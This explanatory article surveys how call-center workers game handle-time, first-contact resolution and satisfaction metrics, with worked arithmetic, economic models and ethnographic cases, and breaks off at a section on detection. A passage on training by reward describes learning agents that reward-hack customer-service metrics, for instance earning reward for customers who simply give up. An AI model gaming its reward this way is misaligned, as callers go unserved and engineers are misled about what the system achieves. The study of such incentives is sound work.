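# How call-center agents game handle-time, resolution and satisfaction targets, and which of these practices a learning agent would find

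## How are call-center agents measured, and what counts as gaming?

Call-center agents answer telephone calls on behalf of a company or public body. They explain bills, book repairs, cancel contracts and take complaints, and many now answer email and chat messages too. Because the phone system logs every call, managers can measure an agent's work in detail that few other jobs allow, including how long calls last, how many customers call back and how callers rate the service. Agents sometimes improve these numbers in ways that don't help callers or that harm them, which is called metric gaming. For example, an agent who hangs up on someone with a difficult problem adds a short call to their record but leaves the problem unsolved.

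*The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed almost 2,500 centers with 475,000 employees in 17 countries. Its figures are nearly twenty years old, but they give an idea of how the industry is structured. The typical center had 49 employees, though three quarters of agents worked in centers with 230 or more. Most centers mainly took incoming calls, and a call typically lasted three to four minutes.

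### From the queue to the contract

A caller usually hears a recorded menu and then joins a queue. Routing software, called an automatic call distributor, assigns each waiting call to an agent by rules that managers set, such as language or product. The agent greets the caller, follows a script or a fixed order of steps, looks up the account, and afterwards writes a note and picks a code for the type of call. The software then offers the next call. Callers who tire of waiting hang up (known as abandonment), and many of them call again, which makes a long queue longer.

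Agents work in teams under a supervisor, who can see each agent's current performance on a screen. Christl's *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (2023), based mainly on manuals from the software vendor Genesys, likens the queue to a virtual assembly line. Genesys says it has 4,000 customers with 720,000 workers on its system. The management scholar Stephen Deery had already compared most centers to production lines in his foreword to Burgess and Connell's *Developments in the Call Centre Industry* (2006), although he wrote that some had moved to a looser model that left agents more room for judgment.

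Many companies outsource their calls. Outsourcing firms ran a third of the centers that Holman and colleagues surveyed but employed 56 percent of the workers. They paid 18 percent less than in-house centers and typically checked on agents weekly, compared with monthly at in-house centers.

The client's contract sets the firm's targets and often much else about how it works. Under Comcast and StarTek's *Master Services Agreement* (2013), StarTek, an outsourcing firm, may use only the scripts and procedures that Comcast, the American cable company, has authorized. Comcast can listen to live calls from its own offices, and the agreement allows for a bonus on top of the hourly rate in months when StarTek meets its service targets.

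Some public bodies penalize call-center contractors for missing service targets. Maryland DoIT's *Call/Center Services 2025 Task Order Service Level Agreements*, from the state's technology department, requires contractors to answer 85 percent of calls within 20 seconds, and an agency may withhold up to 10 percent of the monthly charges for missed standards. The *Service Level Agreement* from New Jersey's Department of Banking and Insurance (DOBI) sets a dollar penalty for each missed standard. The contractor owes $5,000 for any month in which agents resolve fewer than 75 percent of inquiries at the first encounter.

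Neither state's list includes a target for call length. But shorter calls free agents sooner, and with a fixed number of staff, that is the main way to answer more calls within 20 seconds.

### Six measures and who records them

The formulas below for handle time, first-contact resolution and satisfaction follow *Mastering Call Center Metrics*, a guide from the call-center software company Vonage. The other three formulas are the usual ratios.

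| Measure | Formula | Who produces the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average handle time | (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ calls handled | The phone system |
| First-contact resolution | contacts that settle the matter at once ÷ all contacts | The agent, the customer, or software that looks for repeat contacts |
| Repeat-contact rate | contacts that the same customer follows with another inside a set window ÷ all contacts | Software that matches customer records |
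| Transfer rate | calls that the agent passes to someone else ÷ calls handled | The phone system |
| Satisfaction score | ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 ÷ all ratings received | Customers who answer the survey |
| Quality audit | points awarded ÷ points available, over a sample of calls | A supervisor, quality staff or the client |

After-call work is the time after a call when the agent writes notes and the software sends no new calls. An agent who takes 40 calls in a day, with 150 minutes of talk, 20 of hold and 30 of after-call work, has an average handle time of five minutes.

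In a quality audit, somebody listens to a few recordings and fills in a scoring form. Salesforce's *Why the Days of Call Time Measurement are Long Gone* lists the usual items as the greeting, the capture of customer data, the relevance of the information and the accuracy of the call code. *Chapter 7* of a trade guide, by the industrial psychologist D'Ausilio, cites a 2002 survey in which centers most often monitored either four or five calls per agent each month, or ten or more. For an agent with 800 calls a month, ten is little more than 1 percent. Christl found that newer software can assess the wording and tone of recorded calls automatically, which would remove the problem of small samples where employers use it.

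How an agent can game a measure depends on who records it. An agent can change a time logged by the phone system only by changing what happens on the line, such as by ending the call, but can raise a self-reported resolution rate just by marking more issues as resolved. Kustomer's *First Contact Resolution (FCR)*, a software vendor's guide, describes agents' own reports as reliable for simple inquiries but open to gaming when managers judge agents by them.

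The other ways of measuring resolution have faults too. *First Contact Resolution*, an article in the trade magazine Call Centre Helper, points out that a customer may believe during the call that the fix works and find out later that it doesn't, and that a customer who calls again may have a new question. It favors sending the customer a summary a few days later and letting them reopen the case.

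### Where the definitions leave room

Two centers can use the same name for a measure and reward opposite conduct, because the fine print differs. Transfers are a good example.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests AI systems on office tasks in the customer database of an invented company. One task is to find the service agent with the lowest average handle time. Under the accompanying policy, handle time runs from the opening of a case to its closing, and cases transferred from one agent to another are excluded. Suppose an agent has three cases that last 20 minutes, 30 minutes and four hours, for an average of 97 minutes. If the agent transfers the four-hour case to a colleague, the average falls to 25 minutes. The case is excluded from the colleague's average too, so the four hours don't count toward anyone's handle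 time.

The benchmark also counts transfers against the agent who makes them. A manager who looked only at handle time would see a fast worker, and would need the transfer count to see that handle time fell as transfers rose. Huang and colleagues' company is synthetic, so its rule doesn't show how many real centers exclude transferred cases.

However, including transferred calls in the average does not fix the problem by itself, because the first agent's part of a transferred call then counts as a short call. Suppose an agent's calls last 4, 4 and 10 minutes, an average of 6. If the agent transfers the long call after one minute, the average drops to 3 if that minute counts and to 4 if the whole call is excluded. The ordinary formula thus rewards a quick transfer more than excluding the call does. To remove the gain, a center would have to count all of the customer's time, including the time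 with the second agent, toward the first agent's average.

Resolution rates similarly depend on how transfers are counted. *First Call Resolution Rate*, in OpsDog's catalog of business metrics, excludes any call that the agent transfers or escalates. The consultancy West Monroe likewise requires one interaction with one person. New Jersey DOBI disqualifies only encounters that go to a supervisor or need a follow-up contact. If an agent transfers a billing question to a colleague who answers it, the call fails under the first two definitions but seems to pass under New Jersey's. However, an agent can protect the New Jersey figure by talking a caller out of asking for a supervisor.

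The resolution rate also depends on the window within which a repeat contact counts against the agent. Atlassian, which sells help-desk software, recommends at least 24 to 48 hours. Kustomer gives 24 to 72 hours as typical, Fini's *First contact resolution (FCR)* gives seven to fourteen days, and OpsDog gives ten business days. If a customer calls back because a router has failed again on the fifth day, the first call counts as resolved under the shortest of these windows but not under the longest. A billing error that returns with the next monthly invoice falls outside all of them. Shortening the window can only raise the measured resolution rate, because a repeat call outside it no longer counts against the agent. The vendors' figures for a "good" rate are therefore hard to compare, as Fini concedes.

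The satisfaction score is calculated only from returned surveys, so it depends on who receives one. If 70 of 100 callers are satisfied and all 100 would answer a survey, the true score is 70 percent. If 18 of the 30 dissatisfied callers never get the survey, 70 of the remaining 82 are satisfied and the score rises to 85 percent, which is New Jersey DOBI's target. The department approves the survey, but its performance standard has no rule on which callers must get it.

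Exclusions also affect center-wide measures. Maryland excludes calls abandoned in the first 5 seconds and New Jersey excludes those abandoned in the first 30, so a caller who gives up after 20 seconds counts as abandoned in Maryland but not in New Jersey.

### How the numbers reach the agent

A missed target costs the outsourcing firm money, and its managers pass the target down to teams and then to individual agents. Handle time is a very common measure. The vendor Salesforce exaggerates when it places handle time at the top of every agent's scorecard, in an article that argues for giving it less weight.

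Christl lists ways the software lets managers act on agents' results. Supervisors get alerts about agents whose figures stand out and can book them for coaching. Wallboards, large screens on the office wall, show the team's results. Some systems tie pay to performance ratings and show agents their standing in real time, and some have agents compete with colleagues for points during the day. Managers can also let past results influence how quickly the software assigns an agent the next call. Christl notes that manuals describe what a system can do, so it remains unclear how employers use these functions.

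Agents work to these targets under the threat of losing their jobs. Comcast reserved the right to have StarTek take any person off its calls for any lawful reason, and StarTek must evaluate every agent each month against Comcast's quality guidelines. Christl also describes short-term contracts and low wages as part of the system of control. A bad month can decide whether an agent on probation or a short-term contract keeps the job. New agents are common, and about a third of the workforce in Holman and colleagues' survey had been in the job for less than a year. Typical turnover was 36 percent a year in centers that combined low discretion with heavy monitoring, against 9 percent in the centers with the best jobs. The survey does not show how much of that gap monitoring caused, because the centers may also differ in pay and in the work itself. The next section explains why a given bonus or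 threat makes gaming worthwhile.

### Gaming and what resembles it

Much bad service has nothing to do with gaming. Suppose a call ends after two minutes and the caller's internet still doesn't work. If the agent saw that the problem would take half an hour and ended the call to protect their average handle time, that is metric gaming. The agent would no longer have that reason to end the call if managers stopped tracking handle time.

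The agent may instead have skipped the line test because thirty people were waiting, which is cutting corners under time pressure. Average handle time still improves, but as a by-product, and the agent would go on skipping the test without any handle-time target as long as the queue stayed long. This is hard to tell apart from gaming because managers who want shorter queues usually set handle-time targets too, and the call record shows a two-minute call either way. Very short calls suggest gaming if they cluster in the last days of a bonus period, and time pressure if they come whenever the queue is long.

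Call avoidance means keeping oneself from being offered calls while appearing to work. For example, an agent who has finished the notes might stay in after-call work for five more minutes to rest. This often worsens the agent's own figures because the extra minutes count toward handle time, so it would be odd to call it gaming that metric.

In other cases agents do as they are told, without gaming anything, and the rules themselves block the caller. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies the telephone line for food benefits in Missouri. Applicants had to complete an interview, but the state had too few interviewers. Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. A judge found that the state had violated applicants' right to due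 process. Management's rules and agents' gaming can also reinforce each other. For example, the regulator Ofcom (2026) found that the commission scheme at the British cable company Virgin Media rewarded agents for obstructing cancellations.

### Training by reward

Engineers can also use the measures that managers apply to call-center agents to train software that answers customers. A learning agent is an AI system that engineers train to raise a number called the reward. Training runs in episodes, the stretches of interaction over which the reward adds up, here usually one conversation each. After the system talks to a real or simulated customer, a program computes the reward, which may be 1 for a solved case and 0 otherwise, or a satisfaction rating minus a small penalty for each minute. Training then adjusts the system slightly, making its choices more likely if the conversation got a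 high reward and less likely if it got a low one. After many repetitions, the system does whatever got rewarded, whether or not the engineers intended it. Huang and colleagues built CRMArena-Pro for testing, but it has the same parts, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the completed task and a simulated customer who ends the conversation. Reward hacking is the learning agent's counterpart of metric gaming, in which it gets a high reward without the intended result. If the reward is 1 whenever a customer does not call back within seven days, the system gets the same reward for a customer who has given up as for one whose connection works, and a call on the eighth day does not affect the training.

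## Why does it pay an agent to game a target?

An agent who hangs up on a caller gets a better handle time and suffers few of the consequences. The caller has to wait again, and a colleague usually has to solve the problem. Economists treat this as a conflict between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, meaning anyone who works on the principal's behalf, including a call-center agent.

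### Eight calls of half a minute

Suppose an agent takes 40 calls in a day that average 7 minutes, against a target of 6. To meet the target honestly, the agent would have to save a minute on every call, or 40 minutes in all. But the agent could also meet it by answering eight more calls and cutting each one off after half a minute. This adds only 4 minutes of work and lowers the average to about 5.9 minutes (284 minutes over 48 calls).

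If all eight callers ring again and each needs the usual 7 minutes, they create 56 minutes of work. With 100 agents on shift and calls assigned at random, the agent who hung up can expect to do about half a minute of it. The callers needed those 56 minutes in any case, so the center's total workload grows only by the 4 wasted minutes. Hanging up mainly hurts the callers, who wait twice, and the colleagues who do the work.

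The center's average improves as well. Without the hang-ups, 48 callers would have needed 48 calls and 336 minutes, an average of 7 minutes per call. With them, the log contains 56 calls and 340 minutes, an average of 6.1. The average falls by almost a minute even though total call time rises by four minutes.

A bonus for reaching a threshold most strongly tempts agents who have just missed it, because they can close the gap by cheating on a few calls and are less likely to be caught. Suppose the center judges agents by the month against a 6-minute target, and one agent has averaged 6.05 minutes over 800 calls. The agent is 40 minutes over in total and can make that up by cutting off eight calls. If an auditor picks ten of the month's calls at random, the chance of hearing one of the eight is about one in ten. An agent who averages 7 minutes would need to cut off 146 calls, and the same audit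 would catch at least one of them about four times in five. Dislike of cheating also discourages gaming, to a degree that varies from person to person.

### When the measure covers only part of the job

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the "folly of rewarding A while hoping for B". According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), he advised organizations to align rewards with the behavior they want. In a call center, A would be short calls and B would be solved problems.

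That advice is hard to follow when nobody can measure B well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what an employer should do in that case. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. She raised the scores without teaching anything, which is a different problem from the shift of attention that worried the critics. Call centers have both problems, since an agent can rush through a call or hang up on the customer.

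The model needs only a few symbols. Let s be the effort that an agent puts into finishing calls quickly, and q the effort that goes into solving the caller's problem. The phone system measures s, with some random error, and nothing measures q. The agent's pay is

pay = b + a × (measured s)

where b is a fixed wage and a is the bonus for each unit of speed. Effort costs the agent C(s + q), which means that only the total matters and both kinds are equally tiring.

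Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a certain level of total effort and need a reward only to go beyond it. If a is zero, the agent works up to that level and doesn't care how to divide the effort, so a manager can ask for the mix that suits the company. If a is even slightly above zero, the agent earns a bonus for every unit of effort moved from q to s, with no increase in total effort, so the agent moves all of it and q falls to zero. If a call that solves nothing is worth nothing to the company, it has paid for speed that has no value, and a fixed wage would have been better.

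This result is extreme because the two kinds of effort replace each other one for one and nothing but money influences the agent's choice between them. In a more general version, agents put some effort into q without any bonus, and they give up k units of it for each extra unit of s. If we ignore the agent's dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus is

a = (value of one more unit of s) − k × (value of one more unit of q)

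Suppose a unit of speed is worth $1 to the company and a unit of problem-solving is worth $2. If agents give up a quarter of a unit of problem-solving for each unit of speed, the best bonus is 50 cents per unit of speed. At half a unit the best bonus is zero, and above that the company should pay agents to slow down. If faster work makes problem-solving easier, the bonus should exceed $1. The best bonus is also smaller when the measure is noisy and agents dislike uncertain pay.

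The economist George Baker studied a related problem around the same time, in which a measure matches the employer's interest in some situations but not in others. A half-minute call is good service for a caller who wanted the opening hours but bad service for one whose line is dead. The agent knows why the customer called, but the log records only the call's length. An employer who pays agents according to the log will get too many short calls that leave problems unsolved, so Baker too concluded that incentives should be weaker than simpler theories suggest.

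The model implies that a strong handle-time incentive is safe only if managers can also measure whether agents solve problems. Scoring ten calls out of 800 gives them little basis for judging this. The model also implies that a center should separate jobs by how easily it can measure them, with some agents handling routine requests under strong incentives and others handling difficult faults for a fixed wage. Automation may be making handle-time targets less suitable. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 research survey by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reports that customers of many banking call centers already completed about 80 percent of calls themselves through the recorded menu. The calls that still reach agents are presumably the less routine ones, whose quality is harder to judge.

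Some evidence from other industries fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and those who do often check quality carefully. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of similar company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, this is because the managers have no stake in the store's long-term value, and a strong sales bonus would lead them to neglect it. These patterns could have other causes, and none comes from call centers. Prendergast's (1999) review of research on incentives reports more direct evidence that workers move their effort toward whatever the employer pays for. The review also gives the prediction that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs. Call centers with individual bonuses fit that prediction only if the work is simple,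 or if managers wrongly think it is.

### How repeat calls lengthen the queue

De Véricourt and Zhou (2005), in *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure*, start with a large European telecommunications company whose customers had to speak to more than three different agents, on average, to get one problem solved. They describe each agent by μ, the number of calls the agent can handle per hour, and p, the probability that a call solves the customer's problem, so the agent solves pμ problems per hour. Customers with unsolved problems call back and join the same queue.

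An agent whose calls average 6 minutes handles 10 an hour and solves 6 problems if 60 percent of the calls resolve the caller's problem. An agent whose calls average 7 minutes handles only 8.6 an hour but solves 6.9 problems if 80 percent do. The second agent misses a 6-minute target but does more to shorten the queue. Cutting calls from 7 minutes to 6 increases the number of problems solved per hour only if the resolution rate falls by less than a seventh, which here means staying above about 69 percent.

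Small losses matter because call centers have little slack. Gans and colleagues report that agents in large, well-run centers are busy 90 to 95 percent of the time. Suppose 100 agents would be busy 92 percent of the time if every call solved the customer's problem. If one call in ten fails and the customer calls back, there is enough work for 102 agents, and the queue grows until callers give up. A rushed call wastes more staff time than a hang-up. If an agent spends 6 minutes on a call without solving the problem and a colleague then needs 7 minutes to solve it, the center has spent 13 minutes in total. If the first agent had hung up after half a minute, the total would have been 7.5 minutes.

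De Véricourt and Zhou assume that every customer with an unsolved problem calls back, immediately in their basic model. Their routing rules also worked well in simulations where customers called back after a delay. However, customers who give up or move to a competitor don't lengthen the queue, so a manager who watched only waiting times would mistake their departure for an improvement.

The authors believe that agents at the European company failed to solve even simple problems because staff turnover was high and pay depended on handle time or the number of calls. They base this on experience and did not test it. They also note that well-trained agents are often both faster and better than others. This makes the harm from targets hard to see in a center's records. Agents with short calls may also solve more problems because they know the systems well. A manager who sees this pattern may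 conclude that everyone should speed up, but pressing the other agents to match those times would just make them skip steps.

### How pay and routing interact

An agent's reason to hurry also depends on what happens after the call. *Routing and Staffing When Servers Are Strategic* models agents who dislike working fast but value idle time between calls. If the software gives the next call to whoever has been idle longest and callers are always waiting, an agent who finishes early gets no rest. Only if the center has enough staff for agents to have some idle time does the model have a stable outcome, in which no agent would gain by changing their own speed while the others kept theirs. A center without that idle time needs another way to make agents work fast, such as handle-time targets.

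Where managers have the software send calls to fast agents first, the incentive to be fast also depends on the form of pay. Fast agents on an hourly wage get more work for the same money, while those paid per call earn more both because they finish calls sooner and because they are sent more of them.

*Staffing, Routing, and Payment to Trade off Speed and Quality* treats staffing, routing and pay as one decision. In its model, agents choose their speed in their own interest, faster work is lower in quality, and pay depends on both. The paper finds that a simple piece rate can lead agents to choose the speeds that are best for the whole system. Depending on the costs, the best system may have idle agents while some customers abandon the queue. The result is mathematical and assumes that the employer can pay for quality, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer cannot do. In a press release from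 BlueSky PR, Dongyuan Zhan, one of the researchers, says that rewarding the number of calls often leads employees to ring customers just to hang up on them. The release gives no data for this and describes the research as theoretical.

Piece rates also shift the cost of quiet periods from the company to its agents. *Balancing Agent Retention and Waiting Time in Service Platforms* studies agents who are paid piece rates to sell car insurance by phone from home. Idle agents cost such a company little, but they may quit if they get too little work.

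Routing can also reduce the gain from hanging up. De Véricourt and Zhou examine a rule that sends repeat callers back to the agent they spoke to before, because that agent may need less time. Under this rule, the agent in the example above would have to take the 56 minutes of repeat calls personally. The software would have to recognize a repeat caller before anyone answers, which the European company's system could not do.

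### The case for keeping targets

Managers have good reason to care about handle time. Gans and colleagues report that capacity, mainly staff, makes up 60 to 70 percent of operating expenses in most call centers. Cutting the average call from 7 minutes to 6 without losing quality would reduce the staff time needed by a seventh, which could save up to 9 or 10 percent of operating expenses. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, agents on a fixed wage do some work but would do more for a bonus. Prendergast's evidence supports both the case for targets and the case against them, because workers who respond to pay will work harder for a bonus and will also shift effort away from whatever the bonus leaves out. The evidence does not settle whether a handle-time target raises the number of problems solved, since a center can record more calls per hour while solving fewer problems.

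The forecasting argument is the most secure because it rests on arithmetic. If a center expects 600 calls in an hour, it has enough work for 70 agents at 7 minutes per call and for 60 at 6 minutes. Nobody can schedule staff without an estimate of handle time, but gaming can make that estimate wrong. In the example above, 48 customers needed 340 minutes of work, including the wasted calls. A planner who multiplied 48 customers by the reported average of 6.1 minutes would schedule only about 291 minutes, 14 percent too few.

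A center can stop using the measure as a personal target but keep it for planning. The planner needs an average over all agents, and agents have no reason to distort it if their pay and jobs don't depend on it. The drawback is that some agents may slow down, and the center would have to rely on supervision or rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules as a substitute for bonuses where performance is hard to measure. A center could forbid agents to end a call before the customer does. *On the folly of hoping for A* likewise criticizes research on management control for treating measurement and pay as enough to get the behavior a company wants.

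De Véricourt and Zhou suggest a better measure of an agent, the number of problems solved per hour of calls. If the agent in the example solves 32 problems in 280 minutes of calls, the rate is 6.9 an hour. The eight hang-ups reduce it slightly, to 6.8, so the agent gains nothing by cutting callers off. But the center has to know which problems the agent solved. If it judges this by whether customers call back, a common test according to *Threshold Routing to Trade Off Waiting and Call Resolution in Call Centers*, an agent can also raise the rate by discouraging further calls.

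## How do agents shorten their calls without helping the caller?

In the last section's example, an agent met a handle-time target by cutting off eight callers after half a minute each. Agents at an Israeli bank did something similar in 1999 but hung up even sooner, and the bank's call-center records give the best measurement of the practice. Agents can also shorten calls by pretending the line is bad, transferring callers they could have helped, telling callers to ring back and choose another option, or skipping the notes afterwards.

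### Hanging up

The agent answers the call, perhaps gives the greeting, and hangs up. The phone system logs a completed call of a few seconds, which lowers the agent's average handle time and raises their call count. The center's waiting-time figures don't suffer, because the caller did reach an agent. A caller who rings back has to go through the recorded menu again and join the end of the queue. If they get through quickly, the center has answered two calls on time instead of one.

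Agents at one bank's call center shortened their calls by hanging up on customers. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examines a record of every call to the center in 1999. The center was small, with at most 13 regular agents working at a time, and about 450,000 callers asked to speak to an agent that year. From January to October, 7 percent of the calls that agents took lasted less than 10 seconds. The manager discovered the hang-ups and took steps in October to stop them, and in November and December only 2 percent of calls were that short.

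*Empirical Analysis of a Call Center* (Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn, 2001), an earlier and longer study of the same records, breaks the figures down by month and by agent. The last two columns below are for the agent who had by far the most short calls.

| Month (1999) | All agents: calls under 10 seconds | All agents: average call | One agent: calls under 10 seconds | One agent: average call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
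| January | 5.7% | 184 s | 17.1% | 203 s |
| March | 8.4% | 184 s | 22.4% | 189 s |
| May | 8.8% | 197 s | 32.9% | 191 s |
| July | 8.1% | 182 s | 35.8% | 140 s |
| October | 5.1% | 181 s | 23.5% | 127 s |
| November | 2.2% | 196 s | 0.2% | 154 s |
| December | 2.2% | 207 s | 0.2% | 190 s |

By these figures, agents had about 20,700 calls of under 10 seconds between January and October. At the rate of the last two months, they would have had about 6,300. The difference of about 14,000 is a fair estimate of the hang-ups, or about one in twenty of the calls that agents took. The agent in the table had about 4,800 of the short calls, nearly a quarter of them.

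This before-and-after comparison has no second center as a control, so something else could have changed that autumn. But the agent in the table went from 455 short calls in October to 4 in November, which is hard to explain any other way.

The managers took at least ten months to notice the problem, and they noticed because an unreasonable number of customers complained. Mandelbaum and colleagues write that the averages managers normally use had hidden it. The extra short calls lowered the center's average call length by about 10 seconds, while the monthly average varied between 175 and 211 seconds for other reasons.

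The agent's average call time didn't give a clear warning either. In January this agent's calls were longer on average than the center's, although one in six ended within 10 seconds. By July the agent's average had dropped to 140 seconds, which made the agent look fast. Without the short calls, the agent's average that month was about 215 seconds, slower than the average of just under 200 for the center as a whole.

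According to the manager, the agents hung up to get extra rest. Brown and colleagues add that hang-ups often come from incentive schemes that put too much weight on short calls, but they are describing call centers in general and give no evidence that this bank had such a scheme. The bank's case is therefore closer to call avoidance than to metric gaming, and the shorter handle times were a by-product.

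Hanging up on a caller gives an agent rest mainly when no other callers are waiting, because software that gives the next call to whoever has been idle longest then puts that agent at the back of the line. Agents who want rest would therefore hang up mostly in quiet hours.

Pay can change when agents hang up. *A Workers' Inquiry in a UK Call Centre* (Woodcock, 2014) retells the researcher Enda Brophy's account of a large center in Rome where workers, classed as freelancers, earned a fee per call. A group organizing against these terms hung up at two minutes and forty seconds, when a call paid the most. At the end of the campaign, the company reclassified the workers as employees and paid compensation, but every member of the group lost their job.

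### Blaming the line

A more careful agent fakes a bad connection before hanging up, saying "Hello? I can't hear you" two or three times or complaining that the caller's voice is breaking up. This affects the same metrics as a plain hang-up but adds 15 or 20 seconds of talk time.

A feigned fault wastes more of the caller's time than a hang-up, because they may check their own phone or move to another room before they ring again. They are also less likely to complain, since they have no reason to think anyone did it on purpose. This matters because complaints exposed the hang-ups at the bank. Feigned faults are also hard to count, because the phone system logs them the same way as real ones.

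The recording is the best evidence of whether an agent is only pretending not to hear the caller. If the caller's voice is clear on it, the agent's claim is suspect, but the agent's headset may be faulty. Woodcock, who worked undercover at a British sales center, came late to one shift and found only headsets with frayed cables that did not work properly. Some workers there damaged the cables deliberately, because a shortage of headsets could take a few of them off the phones. Even a real fault may therefore be the agent's doing.

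### Sending the caller elsewhere

In a needless transfer, the agent listens long enough to see that the problem will take time, says another department deals with it, and passes the call on. As the earlier example showed, this lowers the agent's average handle time whether or not the center counts transferred calls. The caller waits in a second queue and explains the problem again, and the next agent gets a long call with a customer who is already annoyed. Transfers leave a much better record than hang-ups because the phone system logs who transferred the call, when, and to which team.

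An agent can avoid a recorded transfer by telling the caller to ring back and pick a different menu option. The log then contains a short, complete call and no transfer. This is worse for the caller than a transfer, because they have to dial, go through the menu and identify themselves again before joining the right queue. If a center watches transfers closely but doesn't look for repeat calls, its agents have a reason to do this instead of transferring.

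The fullest account of the practice is *Efficiency, productivity and targets*, by the sociologist Anthony Lloyd. He took a job at an outsourced call center in the North East of England, went through its training, and answered calls from a broadband company's customers for six months without telling his employer that he was a researcher. He worked covertly because, he argued, every workplace has practices that are hidden from outsiders.

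Lloyd also talked briefly with about 70 employees during the fieldwork, had longer informal conversations with about 30, and recorded 15 interviews, for which he did disclose his purpose and get consent. His informants were between 18 and 30 years old and earned the minimum wage. He invented names for the center and the client and left out some material to protect people. The study describes practices in detail but can't show how common they were, even within this center.

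Agents there had targets for average handle time, the number of calls taken, and the share of their shift spent on notes or away from the phone. A whiteboard beside each table of twelve workstations showed everyone's handle time, with those above the average in red.

One evening, Lloyd's customer-support team had little to do and its team leader was busy elsewhere. The software began sending the team technical-support calls, which its members weren't trained to handle. The first agents to get these calls told customers that they had "somehow" reached the wrong team and needed to ring back, and soon the whole team was doing the same. The team's average handle time fell because these calls ended almost at once.

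Time pressure can't explain this, since Lloyd writes that the agents were enjoying a quiet shift. Lack of training is a better excuse, because an untrained agent may do real damage to a broadband connection, and sending the customer to a specialist can be the right decision. But the agents could have transferred the calls or taken a message, and they gave the customers a false explanation. Whether the software had sent the calls to this team on purpose or by a routing fault, a customer who rang back and chose the technical option might well have reached the same team again.

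The phone system recorded the agents as working hard throughout. Only a team leader within earshot would have known they weren't, and Lloyd blames the leader's absence as much as the system.

Elsewhere in the same center, agents on the cancellations team made excuses not to take transfers of customers who seemed determined to leave. The team had a weekly target for the share of customers it talked into staying. The target was 60 percent for one agent in the study, and teams that met it earned shopping vouchers.

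Suppose 20 customers reach an agent in a week and 10 agree to stay, a rate of 50 percent. If the agent refuses calls from five who have already signed up with a competitor, the rate rises to 10 out of 15, or 67 percent, and the agent meets the target without persuading anyone else to stay. Each refused customer stays with a colleague who can't cancel the contract, and that colleague's handle time goes up. The refusal doesn't appear on the agent's record because the call never reached them. A later section covers the Virgin Media case, which also involved dropped calls and transfers.

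### Leaving a one-line note, or none

After the call, the agent should write down what the customer wanted and what was done, so that the next agent can carry on from there. Lloyd's colleagues often put a single line on the account instead, and several told him they sometimes wrote nothing.

One-line notes shorten after-call work, and callers don't notice at the time. The agent in the first section took 40 calls in a day with 30 minutes of after-call work, or 45 seconds per call. If one-line notes take 15 seconds, the agent saves 20 minutes over the day and the average handle time falls from 5 minutes to 4.5.

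Cutting a call short makes the customer's next call harder. Lloyd describes customers who had to repeat everything they had said before, and who got angry if the problem was still there. The agents who took these calls were also under pressure, and when the queue was long they had no time to listen to a long summary. They then rushed their own notes, which made the following call harder too.

A short note is sometimes good enough. If a full note takes 30 seconds longer to write than a single line and saves the next agent 2 minutes, it is worth writing when the chance that the caller will ring again about the same thing is more than one in four. That is probably true for an intermittent broadband fault but not for a question about opening hours. The agent who writes the note spends the extra 30 seconds, but the 2 minutes saved almost always go to another agent.

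Skimped notes are the easiest of these practices to prove, because they stay on the customer's account with the agent's name and the time, and a manager can read them months later. Requiring a minimum length would not help much, though, since agents could meet it by pasting in stock phrases.

Agents can also avoid calls by stretching the time for notes. Woodcock describes a worker who pretended to be writing up calls to delay the next one.

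### What the ethnographers make of it

That same worker hung up as soon as a customer answered. In Woodcock's center the software dialed the customers, who had not asked for a call, so the hang-up probably inconvenienced them less than the sales pitch would have. A supervisor looked into the worker's records because they showed no time on calls, and the managers fired him in the middle of his shift. They then called everyone else into a conference room and spent at least half an hour on what he had done and what would happen to anyone who tried it.

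Hanging up on callers improves an agent's figures in a center that answers calls and pushes for speed. In a sales center, which needs long conversations, the resulting lack of talk time is an obvious problem.

Lloyd's center was more forgiving in at least one case. Managers found out that a 19-year-old agent, early in his employment, was "dropping calls" to avoid customers. His team leader was new and wanted to show that she could handle difficult staff, so she fought to keep him. He lasted about five months, then lost the job for an unrelated reason. He had collected three minor infractions in under an hour while trying to get a refused holiday request changed. The two cases are too few to say how managers usually punish hang-ups, but they show that an agent can't predict the penalty from the act alone.

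The two researchers also disagree about why agents do these things. Woodcock sees them as resistance, part of what he calls the refusal of work, and groups them with long smoking breaks, faked illness and quitting. He takes the categories from Kate Mulholland's study of an Irish call center, where workers also faked sales. Woodcock's colleagues couldn't, because a quality team checked the recording of every sale.

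Lloyd is wary of the word "resistance." He thinks call-center workers often know they are exploited and go along with it anyway, and he attributes the short notes and refused transfers to targets. A human-resources manager at the center similarly told him that the emphasis on targets "drives the wrong behaviours."

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. The one-line notes fit Lloyd's, since agents wrote them when team leaders were pressing them to finish. The refused cancellations also fit Lloyd's, because they make little sense without the 60 percent target. The quiet evening fits Woodcock's better, since nobody was pressing the team and its members seem to have sent customers away because they preferred an easy shift. The hang-ups also mostly fit Woodcock's. At the bank and in both ethnographies, agents reportedly hung up to rest or to avoid the customer, and only the workers in Rome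 timed their hang-ups by the pay.

However, Woodcock's category is loose enough to include almost anything an employee does to work less, and he accepts that small acts of sabotage did little to hurt the company. Separating the two motives would require comparing the center with a similar one that had no targets, which neither researcher could do. Both also belonged to the workforce they described. Woodcock says he joined in the avoidance himself, partly because his colleagues would not have trusted him otherwise.

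### Finding it in the call records

The simplest check is to list each agent's very short calls. The bank's records can be used to test how well this check works and how short a call must be to make the list.

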